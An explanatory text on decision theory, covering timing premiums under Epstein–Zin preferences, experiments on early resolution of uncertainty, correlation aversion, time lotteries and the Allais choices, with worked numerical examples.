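Epstein and colleagues tested Epstein–Zin preferences by working out what they imply about when uncertainty is resolved. They mainly examined the long-run risks model, which Ravi Bansal and Amir Yaron published in 2004. It represents the economy as one consumer whose consumption growth has a small component that persists from month to month. The model accounts for several puzzles about asset prices, including why shares have returned so much more than safe bonds. Its typical values are 7.5 or 10 for relative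 risk aversion and 1.5 for the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, so the consumer prefers early news.

In the thought experiment, the consumer normally learns each month's consumption when the month arrives. Somebody offers to reveal all of it next month instead. The consumer can't use the information to change anything, and the price is a fixed fraction of consumption now and at every later date. The largest fraction the consumer would accept is the timing premium,

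π = 1 − U/U*,

where U is the utility of the usual arrangement and U* is the utility of learning everything next month. With an RRA of 10, π is 29 percent if the volatility of growth is constant and 31 percent if it varies. The same consumer would give up 57 percent to remove the risk altogether in the version with varying volatility, so merely hearing the results early is worth more than half as much to it as safety.

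When EIS is 1 and volatility is constant, Epstein and colleagues derive an exact formula, which we can write as

π = 1 − exp(−½(RRA − 1) · k · σ² · (1 + m)), with k = β²/(1 − β²).

Here σ is the size of the monthly shocks to growth, and m measures how persistent they are. With σ = 0.0078 and β = 0.998, k is about 249. If shocks had no lasting effect on growth, m would be 0 and an RRA of 10 would give a premium of about 7 percent. In the long-run risks model, m is about 3.7 and the premium is 27 percent. A persistent shock affects consumption for years ahead, so early resolution reveals much more.

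Other models of the economy give the same pattern. The following figures from Epstein and colleagues are for models in which growth or disasters are either independent from one period to the next or persistent.

| Model | RRA | EIS | Timing premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth, independent | 10 | 1.5 | 9.5% |
| Long-run risks, persistent | 10 | 1.5 | 31% |
| Rare disasters, independent | 4 | 2 | 18% |
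| Rare disasters, persistent probability | 3 | 1 | 42% |

Epstein and colleagues consider premiums of 20 to 40 percent implausible, and ask why anyone would pay so much "just to know earlier, when I can't even use that information". They admit that their judgment rests on introspection and that others may disagree. The percentages come from models fitted to asset prices, not from observed payments.

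Setting the EIS close to 1/RRA easily produces smaller premiums. But with an RRA of 10, the EIS would be about 0.1, and Bansal and Yaron's model then predicts safe interest rates that are too high or too volatile. Dropping expected utility at each point of the tree doesn't help either. Epstein and colleagues tried preferences that give extra weight to disappointing results, and under one way of matching the two models, the premiums for independent growth roughly doubled.

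The argument is stronger against these models than it is for path equivalence. Someone can think a 31 percent premium absurd and still be willing to pay 1 percent, but path equivalence requires a premium of exactly zero.

### An experiment with YouTube and sliders

Until recently, experiments mostly tested whether people preferred uncertainty to be resolved early or late, and many paid subjects in money. Subjects may want early news about money to help them plan. In *Measuring Preferences Over the Temporal Resolution of Consumption Uncertainty*, Meissner and Pfeiffer (2017) designed an experiment in which the reward was time on YouTube instead of the dull task of moving sliders on a screen, and subjects had to use that time on the spot.

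The 61 subjects, mostly students in Berlin, attended three laboratory sessions, the second a week after the first and the third four weeks after the second. The second and third sessions each lasted 90 minutes, divided into 180 half-minute units. In the choices about timing, subjects decided whether to toss a coin at the end of the first session (option A) or at the start of the third (option B). The coin determined whether the third session would contain 170 units of YouTube and 10 of work, or the reverse.

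Option A, the early toss, always came with 100 units of YouTube in the middle session. Option B, the late toss, came with between 30 and 170 units across 14 choices. A subject who chooses option A until option B comes with about 115 units gives up about 15 units for the early toss. Expected consumption in option A is 100 + 90 = 190 units, so the timing premium is 15/190, or about 8 percent. The method doesn't assume any theory of preferences.

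The average premium was 4.5 percent and the median was zero. Meissner and Pfeiffer classify about 59 percent of subjects as approximately indifferent because their premiums were below 2 percent. Another 26 percent had premiums between 2 and 10 percent, and 15 percent had larger ones, including two people who would give up more than a third of their YouTube time. Nobody had a strong preference for the late toss.

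Meissner and Pfeiffer also gave subjects choices that did not vary the date of the toss. They used these choices to estimate each person's α, β and ρ, and then predicted each person's timing premium from the Epstein–Zin formula. The predicted premiums did not correlate significantly with the actual ones. For the subjects as a group, the estimates of α and ρ were both 0.708. When α and ρ are equal, the formula reduces to expected utility, which predicts indifference to the date of the toss.

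The published version, *Measuring preferences over the temporal resolution of consumption uncertainty* (2022), has some different results. Subjects gave up around 5 percent of their consumption on average, but the correlation between predicted and actual premiums was negative. Kubler and colleagues report that roughly 40 percent of these subjects were indifferent to timing.

So path equivalence describes a large group of people in this setting, and a sizeable group violates it. The violations don't follow the pattern that Epstein–Zin preferences predict. The stakes were small and the wait was five weeks, so the results are weak evidence of how people would feel about learning their lifetime consumption. They may also overstate the pure preference for early news because, as Meissner and Pfeiffer acknowledge, some subjects may have found it useful to know how long they would be watching YouTube.

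Another experiment challenges the wider family of models. In theories such as that of Kreps and Porteus, people choose between gradual and immediate news in the same way whether the uncertainty concerns a value, such as the size of a prize, or a probability, such as the chance of winning it. In *The Resolution of Uncertainty in the Value and Probability Domains* (2024), most subjects resolved uncertain values gradually but uncertain probabilities all at once, for both gains and losses. The paper explains this by "process utility", which takes into account how people process the information. If that is right, a curved u is the wrong explanation for some of people's choices.

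### Three properties that conflict

If large timing premiums are implausible, economists could simply require timing indifference. The difficulty is what they would have to give up. Kubler and colleagues list three properties that many economists want:

- dynamic consistency (they call it time consistency), which requires that a plan the agent prefers at the start is still the one it prefers when the later steps arrive;
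- separation, which means that one can choose the agent's attitude to risk and its attitude to trade-offs over time independently;
- timing indifference.

No standard model combines dynamic consistency, indifference to when uncertainty is resolved, and a separation of risk aversion from willingness to substitute consumption over time for every possible tree. In Kreps and Porteus's dynamically consistent theory, timing indifference leads to expected utility, which rules out the separation.

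| Preferences | Dynamic consistency | Separation | Timing indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected discounted utility | Yes | No | Yes |
| Epstein–Zin | Yes | Partly | No |
| Certainty equivalents at each date | No | Yes | Yes |

Kubler and colleagues say that separation is incomplete for Epstein–Zin preferences because the same two parameters also determine the agent's attitude to when uncertainty is resolved. If a researcher raises the RRA parameter and the agent's behaviour changes, the cause could be greater risk aversion or a stronger taste for early news.

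The model in the last row of the table replaces the risky consumption at each date with its certainty equivalent and then adds up the utilities. It satisfies date-by-date equivalence, so it doesn't matter when uncertainty is resolved. The following example shows how the model violates dynamic consistency, with V(c) = c^¼ for risk and u(c) = √c for time, as before. A fair coin is tossed before date 1. After tails, the agent receives 256 dollars at date 2. After heads, it can choose between 625 dollars at date 1 and 256 dollars at date 2. It receives nothing else.

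Suppose that before the toss the agent plans to take the 256 dollars after heads. It is then certain to get nothing at date 1 and 256 dollars at date 2, which is worth √256 = 16. Planning to take the 625 dollars would give it an even chance of 625 or nothing at date 1, with a certainty equivalent of (½ · 5)⁴ ≈ 39.1, and an even chance of 256 or nothing at date 2, with a certainty equivalent of (½ · 4)⁴ = 16. This is worth √39.1 + √16 ≈ 10.25, so the agent plans to wait for the 256 dollars.

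Then the coin lands heads. The agent now compares √625 = 25 with √256 = 16, and takes the 625 dollars. The original plan was attractive because it made consumption at date 2 the same after heads and tails. The agent no longer has that reason once it knows the coin has landed heads.

### Returns that remove the conflict

Kubler and colleagues show that the three properties are compatible in a more limited setting. Their consumer decides only how much to save and which assets to hold, and has constant RRA and EIS. They assume that at each date, the certainty equivalent of the return on the best portfolio is the same wherever the consumer is in the tree. The simplest case is when returns have the same probability distribution at every point the consumer might reach at that date.

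With constant RRA, the best mix of assets doesn't depend on wealth. The best portfolio then works like a savings account with a known interest rate, the certainty-equivalent return. With constant EIS, the share of wealth to consume depends on that rate but not on wealth. The consumer therefore consumes the same fraction of its wealth after a good year as after a bad one and invests the rest in the same proportions, so it has no reason to revise its plan. This assumes that investment opportunities are the same after either year. My coin example breaks that assumption, because heads opens an opportunity that tails does not.

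Under these conditions, the consumer with date-by-date certainty equivalents saves and invests exactly like an Epstein–Zin consumer with the same RRA and EIS. Only one of them cares about timing, but the assumption about returns excludes the trees on which they disagree. If all the news came early and affected later returns, those returns would be certain within each branch but would differ between branches, which the assumption rules out.

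The two consumers still disagree about how much to pay for early news. With independent growth, an RRA of 10 and an EIS of 1.5, the Epstein–Zin consumer would pay 9.5 percent of its consumption and the other would pay nothing. We can't tell from data on saving and investment in such an economy which consumer we have, so success in explaining asset prices there is not evidence for a preference about when uncertainty is resolved.

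When returns don't satisfy the assumption, the consumer may want to change its plan. Kubler and colleagues compare a consumer who sticks to the original plan with one who foresees its changes of mind and plans around them, and they judge both by the original preferences. In a simulation based on historical returns with an RRA of 10, the loss from changing plans is about 1 percent of consumption or less if EIS is between 0.5 and 0.75. For an EIS of 1.5, the paper reports a loss of about 4 percent in one place and about 7 percent in another. Timing indifference and separation may therefore lead to only a small loss from dynamic inconsistency if EIS is low, but the loss is noticeable at the values the long-run risks model uses.

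### Is waiting part of the experience?

The histories in these models contain only consumption. A defender of experience equivalence can add to them the dread, hope or suspense of waiting, as with the student who worries through the holiday.

Andrew Caplin and John Leahy developed a theory along these lines in *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings* (2001). Their agents maximize expected utility over psychological states, which can depend on beliefs about the future as well as on present consumption. Suppose the agent's dread during date 1 is √p, where p is its probability of tails. A late toss leaves p at ½ and causes dread of about 0.71. An early toss causes dread of 1 after tails and 0 after heads, or 0.5 on average, so the agent prefers the early toss. If dread were p² instead, the late toss would cause 0.25 and the early toss 0.5 on average, so the agent would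 prefer the late toss.

Suspense requires still more information about the tree. In *Suspense and Surprise* (2015), Jeffrey Ely, Alexander Frankel and Emir Kamenica measure the suspense of a moment by how much the audience expects its beliefs to move next, and surprise by how much they have just moved. One version of suspense is the standard deviation of the next belief. By this measure, a coin toss without a forecast has a suspense of 0.5. Adding the forecast that is right three times in four gives a suspense of 0.25 before the forecast and about 0.43 before the toss, for a total of about 0.68. A listener who enjoys suspense would want the forecast, even though it doesn't change the chances of heads and tails.

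Adding such feelings to the history could either rescue the axiom or leave it ruling out nothing, depending on how much of the agent's beliefs we add.

| The history includes | What experience equivalence still forbids |
|---|---|
| Payments | Any preference about timing |
| Payments and the probabilities the agent gives to future payments | Some preferences about timing |
| Payments and all beliefs, including beliefs about later beliefs | Nothing beyond the same-tree condition |

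In an example of the middle row, a student's exam result will arrive either tomorrow or in a month, with equal chances that don't depend on the grade. The university can tell the student today which day it will be, or say nothing. Either way, the student's probability of having passed stays the same until the result arrives, and the result is equally likely to arrive on either day. The axiom therefore requires the student to be indifferent between being told the day and not being told. Many students would prefer to know, which violates even this weaker version of the axiom.

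The version of the axiom in the last row imposes practically no constraint. A complete description of what the agent believes could happen next, including what it could later believe, is the temporal lottery. So two trees have the same experienced histories only if they are the same temporal lottery. Every agent in the theory of Kreps and Porteus therefore satisfies this version, however curved its u is.

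We can therefore use feelings to defend the axiom only if we settle which ones count, and how they depend on beliefs, before looking at the choices we want to explain. If we choose the dread curve to fit a preference for the early toss, we have only renamed the curvature of u. If we instead estimate the curve from what people report feeling while they wait, the same curve has to fit their choices about other lotteries, and it may fail. Epstein and colleagues mention field studies in which many people chose not to learn the results of tests for various diseases, although the results would have been useful. In the YouTube experiment, by contrast, nobody strongly preferred late news. A theory of feelings has to explain why people avoid one kind of news and will pay for another.

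Counting worry as experience can also conflict with dynamic consistency. Suppose a parachute jump is worth 2 units of enjoyment on the day, after allowing for the risk, but anyone who expects to jump spends the month before in dread, which counts as −3. A month ahead, the best plan is not to jump. On the day, the month is over and the jump is worth 2, so the person who planned not to jump now wants to.

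Worry may well be a good reason to pay for early news, but it cannot explain why the consumer in the long-run risks model would pay a premium as large as 31 percent. Epstein and colleagues, who credit the argument partly to Caplin and Leahy, note that anxiety makes a risk harder to bear the longer one has to wait for the result. An anxious person's willingness to take the same risk therefore changes as the date approaches, which is a form of dynamic inconsistency. Epstein–Zin preferences, which the model uses, exclude such changes.

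## Should it matter how good and bad dates go together?

An agent who doesn't care when news arrives may still care which outcomes occur on the same path. Suppose an all-or-nothing lottery pays (100, 100) or (0, 0) at even odds, and a one-of-each lottery pays (100, 0) or (0, 100) at even odds. Both give the agent a 50% chance of 100 dollars on each day. But the all-or-nothing lottery leads to two good days or two bad ones, while the one-of-each lottery always leads to one good day and one bad day.

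An agent who adds up the utilities of the dates must find the two equally good:

½[u(100) + u(100)] + ½[u(0) + u(0)] = u(100) + u(0) = ½[u(100) + u(0)] + ½[u(0) + u(100)].

Neither the shape of u nor discounting makes a difference, because the expected value of a sum over dates depends only on the probabilities at each date. But the agent who takes the square root of the total payment prefers the one-of-each lottery.

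### The axiom behind the sum

Deriving expected discounted utility from axioms requires an assumption that excludes the agent with the square root. One candidate is risk-time reversal, which compares a lottery over paths with a path of lotteries, where each date has its own lottery. The axiom requires indifference between the two whenever they give the same outcome probabilities at every date. Both of our lotteries match the same path of lotteries, with an even chance of 100 dollars on each day, so by transitivity they must be equally good. Risk-time reversal therefore implies date-by-date equivalence, the condition that only the probabilities at each single date matter.

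Without risk-time reversal, the standard assumptions allow two different theories. In the familiar one, the agent applies a possibly curved function φ to each path's discounted sum and then takes the expected value. Applying the same kinds of axiom in the reverse order gives the other theory, in which the agent takes an expected utility at each date, transforms it with another possibly curved function, and then adds the results across dates. Risk-time reversal makes the two theories agree, which is possible only if both functions are straight lines.

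For φ, the proof needs only a pair of lotteries like ours. Choose the prizes so that a good outcome instead of a bad one adds d to the discounted sum at either date, and let s be the sum when both dates are bad. The all-or-nothing lottery then leads to s or s + 2d, and the one-of-each lottery always leads to s + d. Indifference requires

φ(s + d) = ½φ(s) + ½φ(s + 2d)

for all s and d, and the only continuous functions with this property are straight lines. What remains is expected discounted utility.

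### Why a shared life makes a difference

Path equivalence does not require this indifference, because the two lotteries give different chances of complete paths. In our case, one agent lives through both days. If a new agent lived through each day, date-by-date equivalence would follow from experience equivalence, because each agent's whole history would be a single day and both lotteries give the same chances for each day.

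Other papers study the comparison with separate people. *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk* (Ke and Zhang, 2026) describes a policymaker who dislikes inequality and is considering a policy that tosses a coin to decide which of two people gets an income of 1 and which gets 0. If the policymaker evaluates each possible result and then averages, the policy looks bad, because one person always ends up with nothing. If the policymaker first takes each person's expected income, both have ½ and the policy looks equal. When the policymaker evaluates each person's risk separately in this way, the correlation between their incomes doesn't affect the choice.

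Fairness gives a reason to consider each person's chances separately, since the person who ends up with nothing does not receive the other's income. It is harder to see why each day of one life should have its own claim to a fair chance. A defender of date-by-date equivalence can say that a bad day is equally bad whatever happens on other days. That may be true, but it doesn't settle the matter, because an agent who applies a curved φ to the sum also counts each day in the same way and dislikes only the chance that all the days go badly.

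### Intertemporal risk aversion

Traeger (2012), in *Once Upon a Time Preference*, separates two reasons for disliking risk. An agent who likes steady consumption dislikes the ups and downs that chance produces. An agent can also dislike risk in itself, which Traeger calls intertemporal risk aversion. Expected discounted utility allows only the first reason, because it ties the attitude to risk to the taste for steady consumption.

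Let u(x) = √x, with no discounting. The certain paths (25, 25) and (100, 0) each have a total utility of 10. The all-or-nothing lottery gives a total utility of 20 or 0, which also averages 10. An agent with expected discounted utility would therefore accept (25, 25), which totals 50 dollars, in place of a lottery with an expected total of 100 dollars. The agent's apparent strong dislike of risk comes entirely from the preference for steady consumption.

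An agent with intertemporal risk aversion would rather have (100, 0) for certain than the all-or-nothing lottery. A taste for steadiness cannot explain this choice, because (100, 0) is very uneven. The agent finds (0, 100) as good as (100, 0), so by independence the one-of-each lottery is equally good. The agent therefore prefers the one-of-each lottery to the all-or-nothing lottery. Traeger describes this preference, called correlation aversion, as a straightforward consequence of intertemporal risk aversion.

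Traeger sees no convincing normative argument against this attitude. Traeger also requires that the agent not give up anything for early news it cannot use, and that its ranking of lotteries stay the same if they all move to a later date. An agent with intertemporal risk aversion and a finite horizon that meets both requirements cannot discount the future merely because it is the future.

The conflict arises because discounting makes later risks smaller. Suppose φ(z) = −2^(−z), and a coin toss gives either 2 units of utility or none. If the utility comes today, the agent finds the toss as good as a certain 0.68 units today. If it comes tomorrow and the agent gives tomorrow's utility half the weight of today's, the toss adds only 1 or 0 to the total, and the agent finds it as good as a certain 0.83 units tomorrow. The agent therefore prefers a certain 0.75 units to the toss if both come today,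 but prefers the toss if both come tomorrow. The toss is as good as the same certain amount on both days only if the days have equal weight. An economist who wants to keep discounting has to drop one of Traeger's requirements or give up intertemporal risk aversion.

Path equivalence also permits the opposite attitude. Someone who wants to watch a two-part detective story may well prefer an even chance of seeing both parts to the certainty of seeing only one.

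Correlation can also matter because it lets the agent infer one payment from another. If the second payment always equals the first, the agent learns the second early, whereas two independent tosses leave it uncertain. An agent who likes early news therefore has a reason to like correlation. Stanca studies agents who have this motive but also dislike correlation. The dislike always prevails if and only if the function that governs risk is concave and has increasing relative risk aversion. This complication doesn't arise in our original pair, because the first day's outcome reveals the second's in both lotteries.

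### Experiments on correlation

*Multiattribute Utility Theory, Intertemporal Utility and Correlation Aversion* (Andersen, Harrison and colleagues, 2016) reports a 2009 experiment that offered choices like ours to 413 adults chosen to represent the Danish population. One option paid a large amount at one date and a small amount at the other, with chance deciding the order. The other option paid either large amounts at both dates or small amounts at both, also by chance. The dates were between two weeks and a year apart. Separate tasks measured each subject's attitudes to immediate risk and to delay.

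The choices showed correlation aversion on average. The estimated φ(z) is proportional to z^0.68, where a power of 1 would mean neutrality. In one set of prizes, the large payment was 3,850 kroner and the small one 100. Facing an even chance of two large payments or two small ones, an agent with the estimated preferences would give up 1,522 of the expected 3,950 kroner to remove the risk. Correlation aversion accounts for 612 kroner of this.

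Rohde and Yu (2022), in *Intertemporal Correlation Aversion*, measured how much lotteries were worth to 256 students without assuming a formula for utility. The students chose between immediate sums of money and lotteries that paid 5 or 10 euros at each of two dates. The two payments were always equal in one lottery, always different in another and independent in a third. On average, students valued the lottery with different payments more than the one with equal payments, by between 5.6 and 8 percent of the value of the independent lottery. Describing the chances date by date rather than path by path did not change the strength of this preference, which is called correlation aversion.

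The students differ widely, which the averages don't show. Depending on the comparison, Rohde and Yu classify 34 to 38 percent of them as neutral to correlation and 12 to 17 percent as liking it.

The independent version also tests the independence axiom. Two independent tosses give each of the four paths a probability of one quarter, which is a half-and-half mixture of the versions with equal and different payments. An agent with expected utility over paths must therefore rank the independent version between the other two. If it dislikes moving from independent to equal payments, it must also dislike moving from different to independent payments. Only 32 to 42 percent of the students had the same attitude in both comparisons.

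Some of this disagreement is probably noise. Both comparisons use the same estimate of what the independent version is worth. If that estimate happens to be too high, the student appears to dislike correlation in one comparison and like it in the other. Such errors would produce a negative relationship between the two measures, which Rohde and Yu found.

*Intertemporal Consumption with Risk* (Lanier, Miao and colleagues, 2022) also reports widespread violations of correlation neutrality and strong evidence of correlation aversion. Taken at face value, these results count against date-by-date equivalence as a description of most people, though not of everyone.

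This evidence is hard to interpret because the experiments paid money, which people can save. Suppose an agent adds up √x over two days and can save but not borrow. After (100, 0) it spends 50 dollars each day and gets 2√50, or about 14.1. After (0, 100) it gets 10, so the one-of-each lottery is worth about 12.1 on average. The all-or-nothing lottery is still worth 10. This agent satisfies date-by-date equivalence for consumption and yet seems averse to correlation between payments. Andersen and colleagues assume that their subjects did not have perfect access to saving and borrowing, which would have let them spread out the payments in this way. An experiment with rewards that subjects consume on the spot, like the one with YouTube, would give clearer evidence.

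### A prize with a random date

A time lottery has a fixed prize and a random date. For example, someone may receive a prize in week 5 or week 15 with equal chances. The average wait is ten weeks, the same as if the prize were certain to arrive in week 10.

With a weekly discount factor of 0.95, the prize in week 10 is worth 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.599 of its immediate value. The gamble between weeks 5 and 15 is worth ½ · 0.95⁵ + ½ · 0.95¹⁵, or about 0.619, so it has the higher discounted expected utility. Getting the prize five weeks sooner adds 0.175, while getting it five weeks later subtracts 0.135, because each further week of delay removes 5% of a smaller value. The utility of the prize multiplies both sides equally, so even an agent who strongly dislikes risks about money must prefer the random date.

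*Time Lotteries* (DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2014) shows that the same conclusion follows for any convex discount function, which includes all the common ones. Over an unlimited future, no discount function can make the agent always prefer the certain date, because the function would have to fall by at least as much each week as the week before and would eventually drop below zero.

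Time lotteries are closely related to our original pair. One such lottery gives exactly one prize, equally likely to arrive in week 5 or week 15. An agent who adds up the value of each date finds it as good as a coin toss that gives either both prizes or neither, so the guarantee of one prize adds nothing to the lottery's value for that agent.

### Do people prefer a certain date?

DeJarnette and colleagues tested this with 197 subjects at the Wharton School. Each subject answered five questions with real prizes of 10 to 20 dollars. Both options in a question had the same prize and the same average delay, but one had more widely spread dates. The first question offered a choice between getting the prize in two weeks for certain and having a 75 percent chance of getting it in one week and a 25 percent chance of getting it in five. Delays ran up to 12 weeks in one treatment and up to 5 weeks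 in the other.

| | Delays up to 12 weeks | Delays up to 5 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the certain date in the first question | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| Choices of the less spread dates, all questions | 60.6% | 47.9% |
| Subjects who always chose the less spread dates | 12.4% | 3.3% |
| Subjects who never did | 2.9% | 9.9% |

Almost nobody behaved as discounted expected utility predicts in all five questions, but few people consistently avoided the more random date either. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) reports that 84.7 percent of subjects, a figure that matches the treatment with longer delays, sometimes chose the more random date and sometimes avoided it. With short delays, choices overall were split almost evenly.

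The money at stake in these choices was also small. With a weekly discount factor of 0.95, the certain date in the first question is worth 0.9025 of the prize and the gamble about 0.906, so choosing the certain date would lose about seven cents on a 20-dollar prize. Careless choices could easily produce an even split, but they would not explain why two thirds preferred the certain date in the treatment with longer delays, which should have made the gamble more attractive.

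DeJarnette and colleagues also checked other explanations. About 82 percent of subjects had convex discounting, and about 40 percent chose approximately according to expected utility when only money was at risk. Dislike of random dates was just as common within each of these groups. It was stronger among people who disliked ordinary risks about money, which discounted expected utility cannot explain. Convenience remains a possible reason, since subjects had to collect delayed payments from the laboratory and may have wanted to know when to go. Two questions reduced this advantage of a known date by making the dates random in both options. Subjects still chose the less spread-out dates 69 percent of the time when the delays were long, but only 45.6 percent of the time when they were short.

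Surveys give mixed results on whether people prefer a certain date to a random one. *Intertemporal choice under timing risk* (Onay and Öncüler, 2007) found in three experiments that people dislike random dates and evaluate them in a rank-dependent way. *Risk and Intertemporal Preferences over Time Lotteries* (Pan, 2022) reports that the 146 business managers in Onay and Öncüler's survey preferred the certain date, especially when the alternative had a small chance of a very early payment. The payments in that survey were large but hypothetical. Ikink, Roelofs and Figner (2023) also found that people disliked an even chance of payment in 1 or 11 months compared with certain payment in 6 months. But in an earlier survey of business owners and managers, by Harrell Chesson and Kip Viscusi, the majority chose the random date.

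### Which assumptions conflict?

Discounted expected utility combines a theory of delay with a theory of risk, and one can keep both while dropping the prediction about random dates. The usual axioms for certain prizes imply that the agent ranks a prize x at date t by βᵗu(x), but they only fix the order of these numbers. If we add the axioms of expected utility, the agent maximizes

E[φ(βᵗu(x))],

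where φ is any increasing function. This is the generalized form that DeJarnette and colleagues derive. If φ is the logarithm, each week of delay costs the same amount, because ln(βᵗu(x)) = t ln β + ln u(x), and the agent is indifferent to the spread of the dates. A function more concave than the logarithm makes the agent prefer the certain date.

| φ(z) | Week 10 for certain | Week 5 or week 15 | Preferred |
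|---|---|---|---|
| z | 0.599 | 0.619 | Random date |
| √z | 0.774 | 0.780 | Random date |
| ln z | −0.513 | −0.513 | Neither |
| −1/z | −1.67 | −1.73 | Certain date |

The square root makes the agent averse to correlation but not to random dates. The same is true of the power 0.68 that Andersen and colleagues estimated. Their average subject would dislike the all-or-nothing lottery but would still gamble on when a single prize arrives, given the same φ and no other income.

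A φ that is concave enough to favour the certain date also affects how the agent wants prizes and dates to be paired. Compare an even chance of 100 dollars today or 20 dollars tomorrow with an even chance of 20 dollars today or 100 dollars tomorrow. It seems natural to want the larger prize to come with the earlier date. DeJarnette and colleagues call this stochastic impatience. Suppose that u(x) = x and that tomorrow's payments count for half. The first gamble then gives 100 or 10, and the second gives 20 or 50. With φ(z) = z, the gambles have values 55 and 35. With φ(z) = log z, their values are equal, since 100 · 10 = 20 · 50. With φ(z) = −1/z, their values are −0.055 and −0.035, so the agent prefers to pair the larger prize with the later date, because this avoids the worst result, 20 dollars tomorrow.

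In the generalized form, stochastic impatience holds exactly when the agent never prefers the certain date. DeJarnette and colleagues also find the conflict outside expected utility, in models that distort probabilities and in Epstein–Zin preferences. Pan proves a version that needs only a very weak form of independence but covers only small spreads around a date.

Both results also assume no future bias. Suppose an agent finds 100 dollars now as good as 110 dollars in a month. If it has no future bias, it will not prefer the 100 dollars when both payments are delayed by a year. A dislike of random dates therefore counts against the combination of some form of independence, stochastic impatience, no future bias and basic requirements such as transitivity, but it doesn't show which of them to reject.

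Pan keeps expected utility and stochastic impatience but drops the condition that rules out future bias. One example is a utility function of the form −(kt² + m(x))^¾, where k is positive and m(x) is smaller for larger prizes. For a fixed prize, each further week of delay lowers utility by more than the last, so the agent prefers a certain date to a lottery over dates with the same average. Because the power is below 1, the agent prefers to pair larger prizes with earlier dates. Pan cites several experiments that found future bias, including one in which most subjects showed it, but describes the evidence on discounting as inconclusive.

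In the published version of their paper, *Time lotteries and stochastic impatience* (2020), DeJarnette and colleagues offer another way out, which keeps independence within each date but relaxes it across dates. The model from the dispute over timing, which adds up the utilities of each date's certainty equivalent, does this. With V(c) = c^¼ and u(c) = √c as before, an even chance of 100 dollars at one date has a quarter of the utility of a certain 100 dollars at that date. The gamble between weeks 5 and 15 then has ¼ · (0.774 + 0.463), or about 0.31, of the utility of the immediate prize, compared with 0.599 for a certain prize in week 10.

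This agent satisfies date-by-date equivalence, so a dislike of random dates is not by itself evidence against that condition. But the agent's dislike is implausibly strong. It values a coin toss between getting the prize in week 9 and getting it in week 11 at only about 0.30, half the value of a certain prize in week 10. Few people would give up half the value of a prize to avoid a week's uncertainty in either direction. The agent does because it treats the two weeks as separate risks, each with an even chance of nothing, even though the prize is certain to arrive.

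## Should branches that never happen count?

Path equivalence lets an agent care about how outcomes at different dates on the same path relate to each other. Expected utility also requires each path to have its own utility, which doesn't depend on the paths that chance might have produced instead. Two well-known cases challenge this requirement: a pair of choices between lotteries that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953, and a mother who has one treat and two children.

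### The Allais choices

Somebody draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and the agent chooses between a safe and a risky option. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, set out two versions of this choice by ticket number, with prizes in millions of dollars.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First choice, risky | 0 | 5 | 1 |
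| Second choice, safe | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second choice, risky | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Many people take the safe option in the first choice and the risky option in the second. No utility function for money fits both. Preferring the safe option in the first choice requires

u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1) + 0.01u(0), and so 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).

Preferring the risky option in the second choice requires the last inequality to run the other way.

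The two choices differ only in the prize for tickets 12 to 100, which is the same whether the agent takes the safe option or the risky one. If ticket 7 is drawn, that prize belongs to a branch that never happened, yet it seems to have changed which option people wanted. Bradley and Stefánsson mention two explanations. People may fear the regret of ending up with nothing after refusing a certain million, or they may think that removing the last 1 percent of risk is worth more than reducing a large risk by 1 percentage point.

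### The mother and the treat

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, describes a mother who has one indivisible treat and two children she likes equally. She is indifferent between giving it to her daughter and giving it to her son, but she would rather toss a coin than do either. This violates independence, under which a coin toss between two equally good outcomes is as good as either one. If the daughter wins the toss, it seems to matter that the son could have won. Peter Diamond had used a case with the same structure in 1967 to object to John Harsanyi's utilitarianism.

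The difficulty for the mother comes after the toss. Suppose the coin lands heads, so the daughter is to get the treat. The mother still has one treat and two children. If she considers only what can still happen, she faces the same choice as before the toss and should want to toss the coin again, and again after that.

### How three premises lead to independence

In 1988, Peter Hammond derived independence from requirements on how an agent chooses over time. *Atemporal dynamic consistency and expected utility theory* (Karni and Schmeidler, 1991) is another standard reference for this link. The derivation needs path equivalence, dynamic consistency and forward-looking choice as premises.

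Suppose an agent prefers lottery A to lottery B. The agent faces a tree that leads with probability p to a choice between A and B, and otherwise to a third lottery, Q.

1. By forward-looking choice, an agent who reaches the choice point treats it as a simple choice between A and B, and takes A.
2. By dynamic consistency, the plan that the agent prefers at the start is the one it still prefers at the choice point. So at the start it prefers the plan of taking A to the plan of taking B.
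3. By path equivalence, the plan of taking A is as good as the one-stage mixture pA + (1 − p)Q, and the plan of taking B is as good as pB + (1 − p)Q, because the path probabilities are the same.

The agent must therefore prefer the mixture with A to the mixture with B, whatever p and Q are, which is what independence requires. The first two steps let us replace a worse lottery with a better one inside the tree, and the third turns the tree into a plain mixture.

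An example from Howard Raiffa, which Lotito retells with a timetable in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, applies this to the Allais choices. An urn contains 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. If the agent draws an orange ball at 9:00, it receives a fixed prize. If it draws a white one, it chooses at 9:05 between 1 million for sure and a gamble that pays 5 million with probability 10/11 and nothing otherwise. At 8:55 the agent has to announce what it will choose.

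The two plans have the same chances as the options in the first Allais choice if an orange ball pays a million, and the same chances as those in the second if it pays nothing. Raiffa asks whether the choice after a white ball should depend on what an orange ball would have paid, and whether the answer at 8:55 should differ from the one at 9:05. Anyone who answers no to both and treats the plans as equivalent to the one-stage lotteries cannot make the usual Allais choices.

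Path equivalence here assumes both that the probabilities along the tree can be multiplied and that it makes no difference whether the agent chooses before or after the draw. Edward McClennen, a philosopher who criticized Hammond's argument, stated these as separate conditions. Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, combine path equivalence and dynamic consistency into one requirement, that the agent always picks the strategy that leads to its favourite lottery over final prizes. *Rationality and dynamic consistency under risk and uncertainty* has three premises much like the ones above, but calls them reduction of sequential choice, dynamic consistency and separability.

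### What an Allais chooser can give up

The rank-dependent rule from earlier, with w(P) = P/(2 − P), can produce the usual Allais choices, for example when the utilities of 0, 1 million and 5 million are 0, 1 and 1.15.

| Choice | Safe option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| First Allais choice | 1 | 0.988 |
| Second Allais choice | 0.0582 | 0.0605 |
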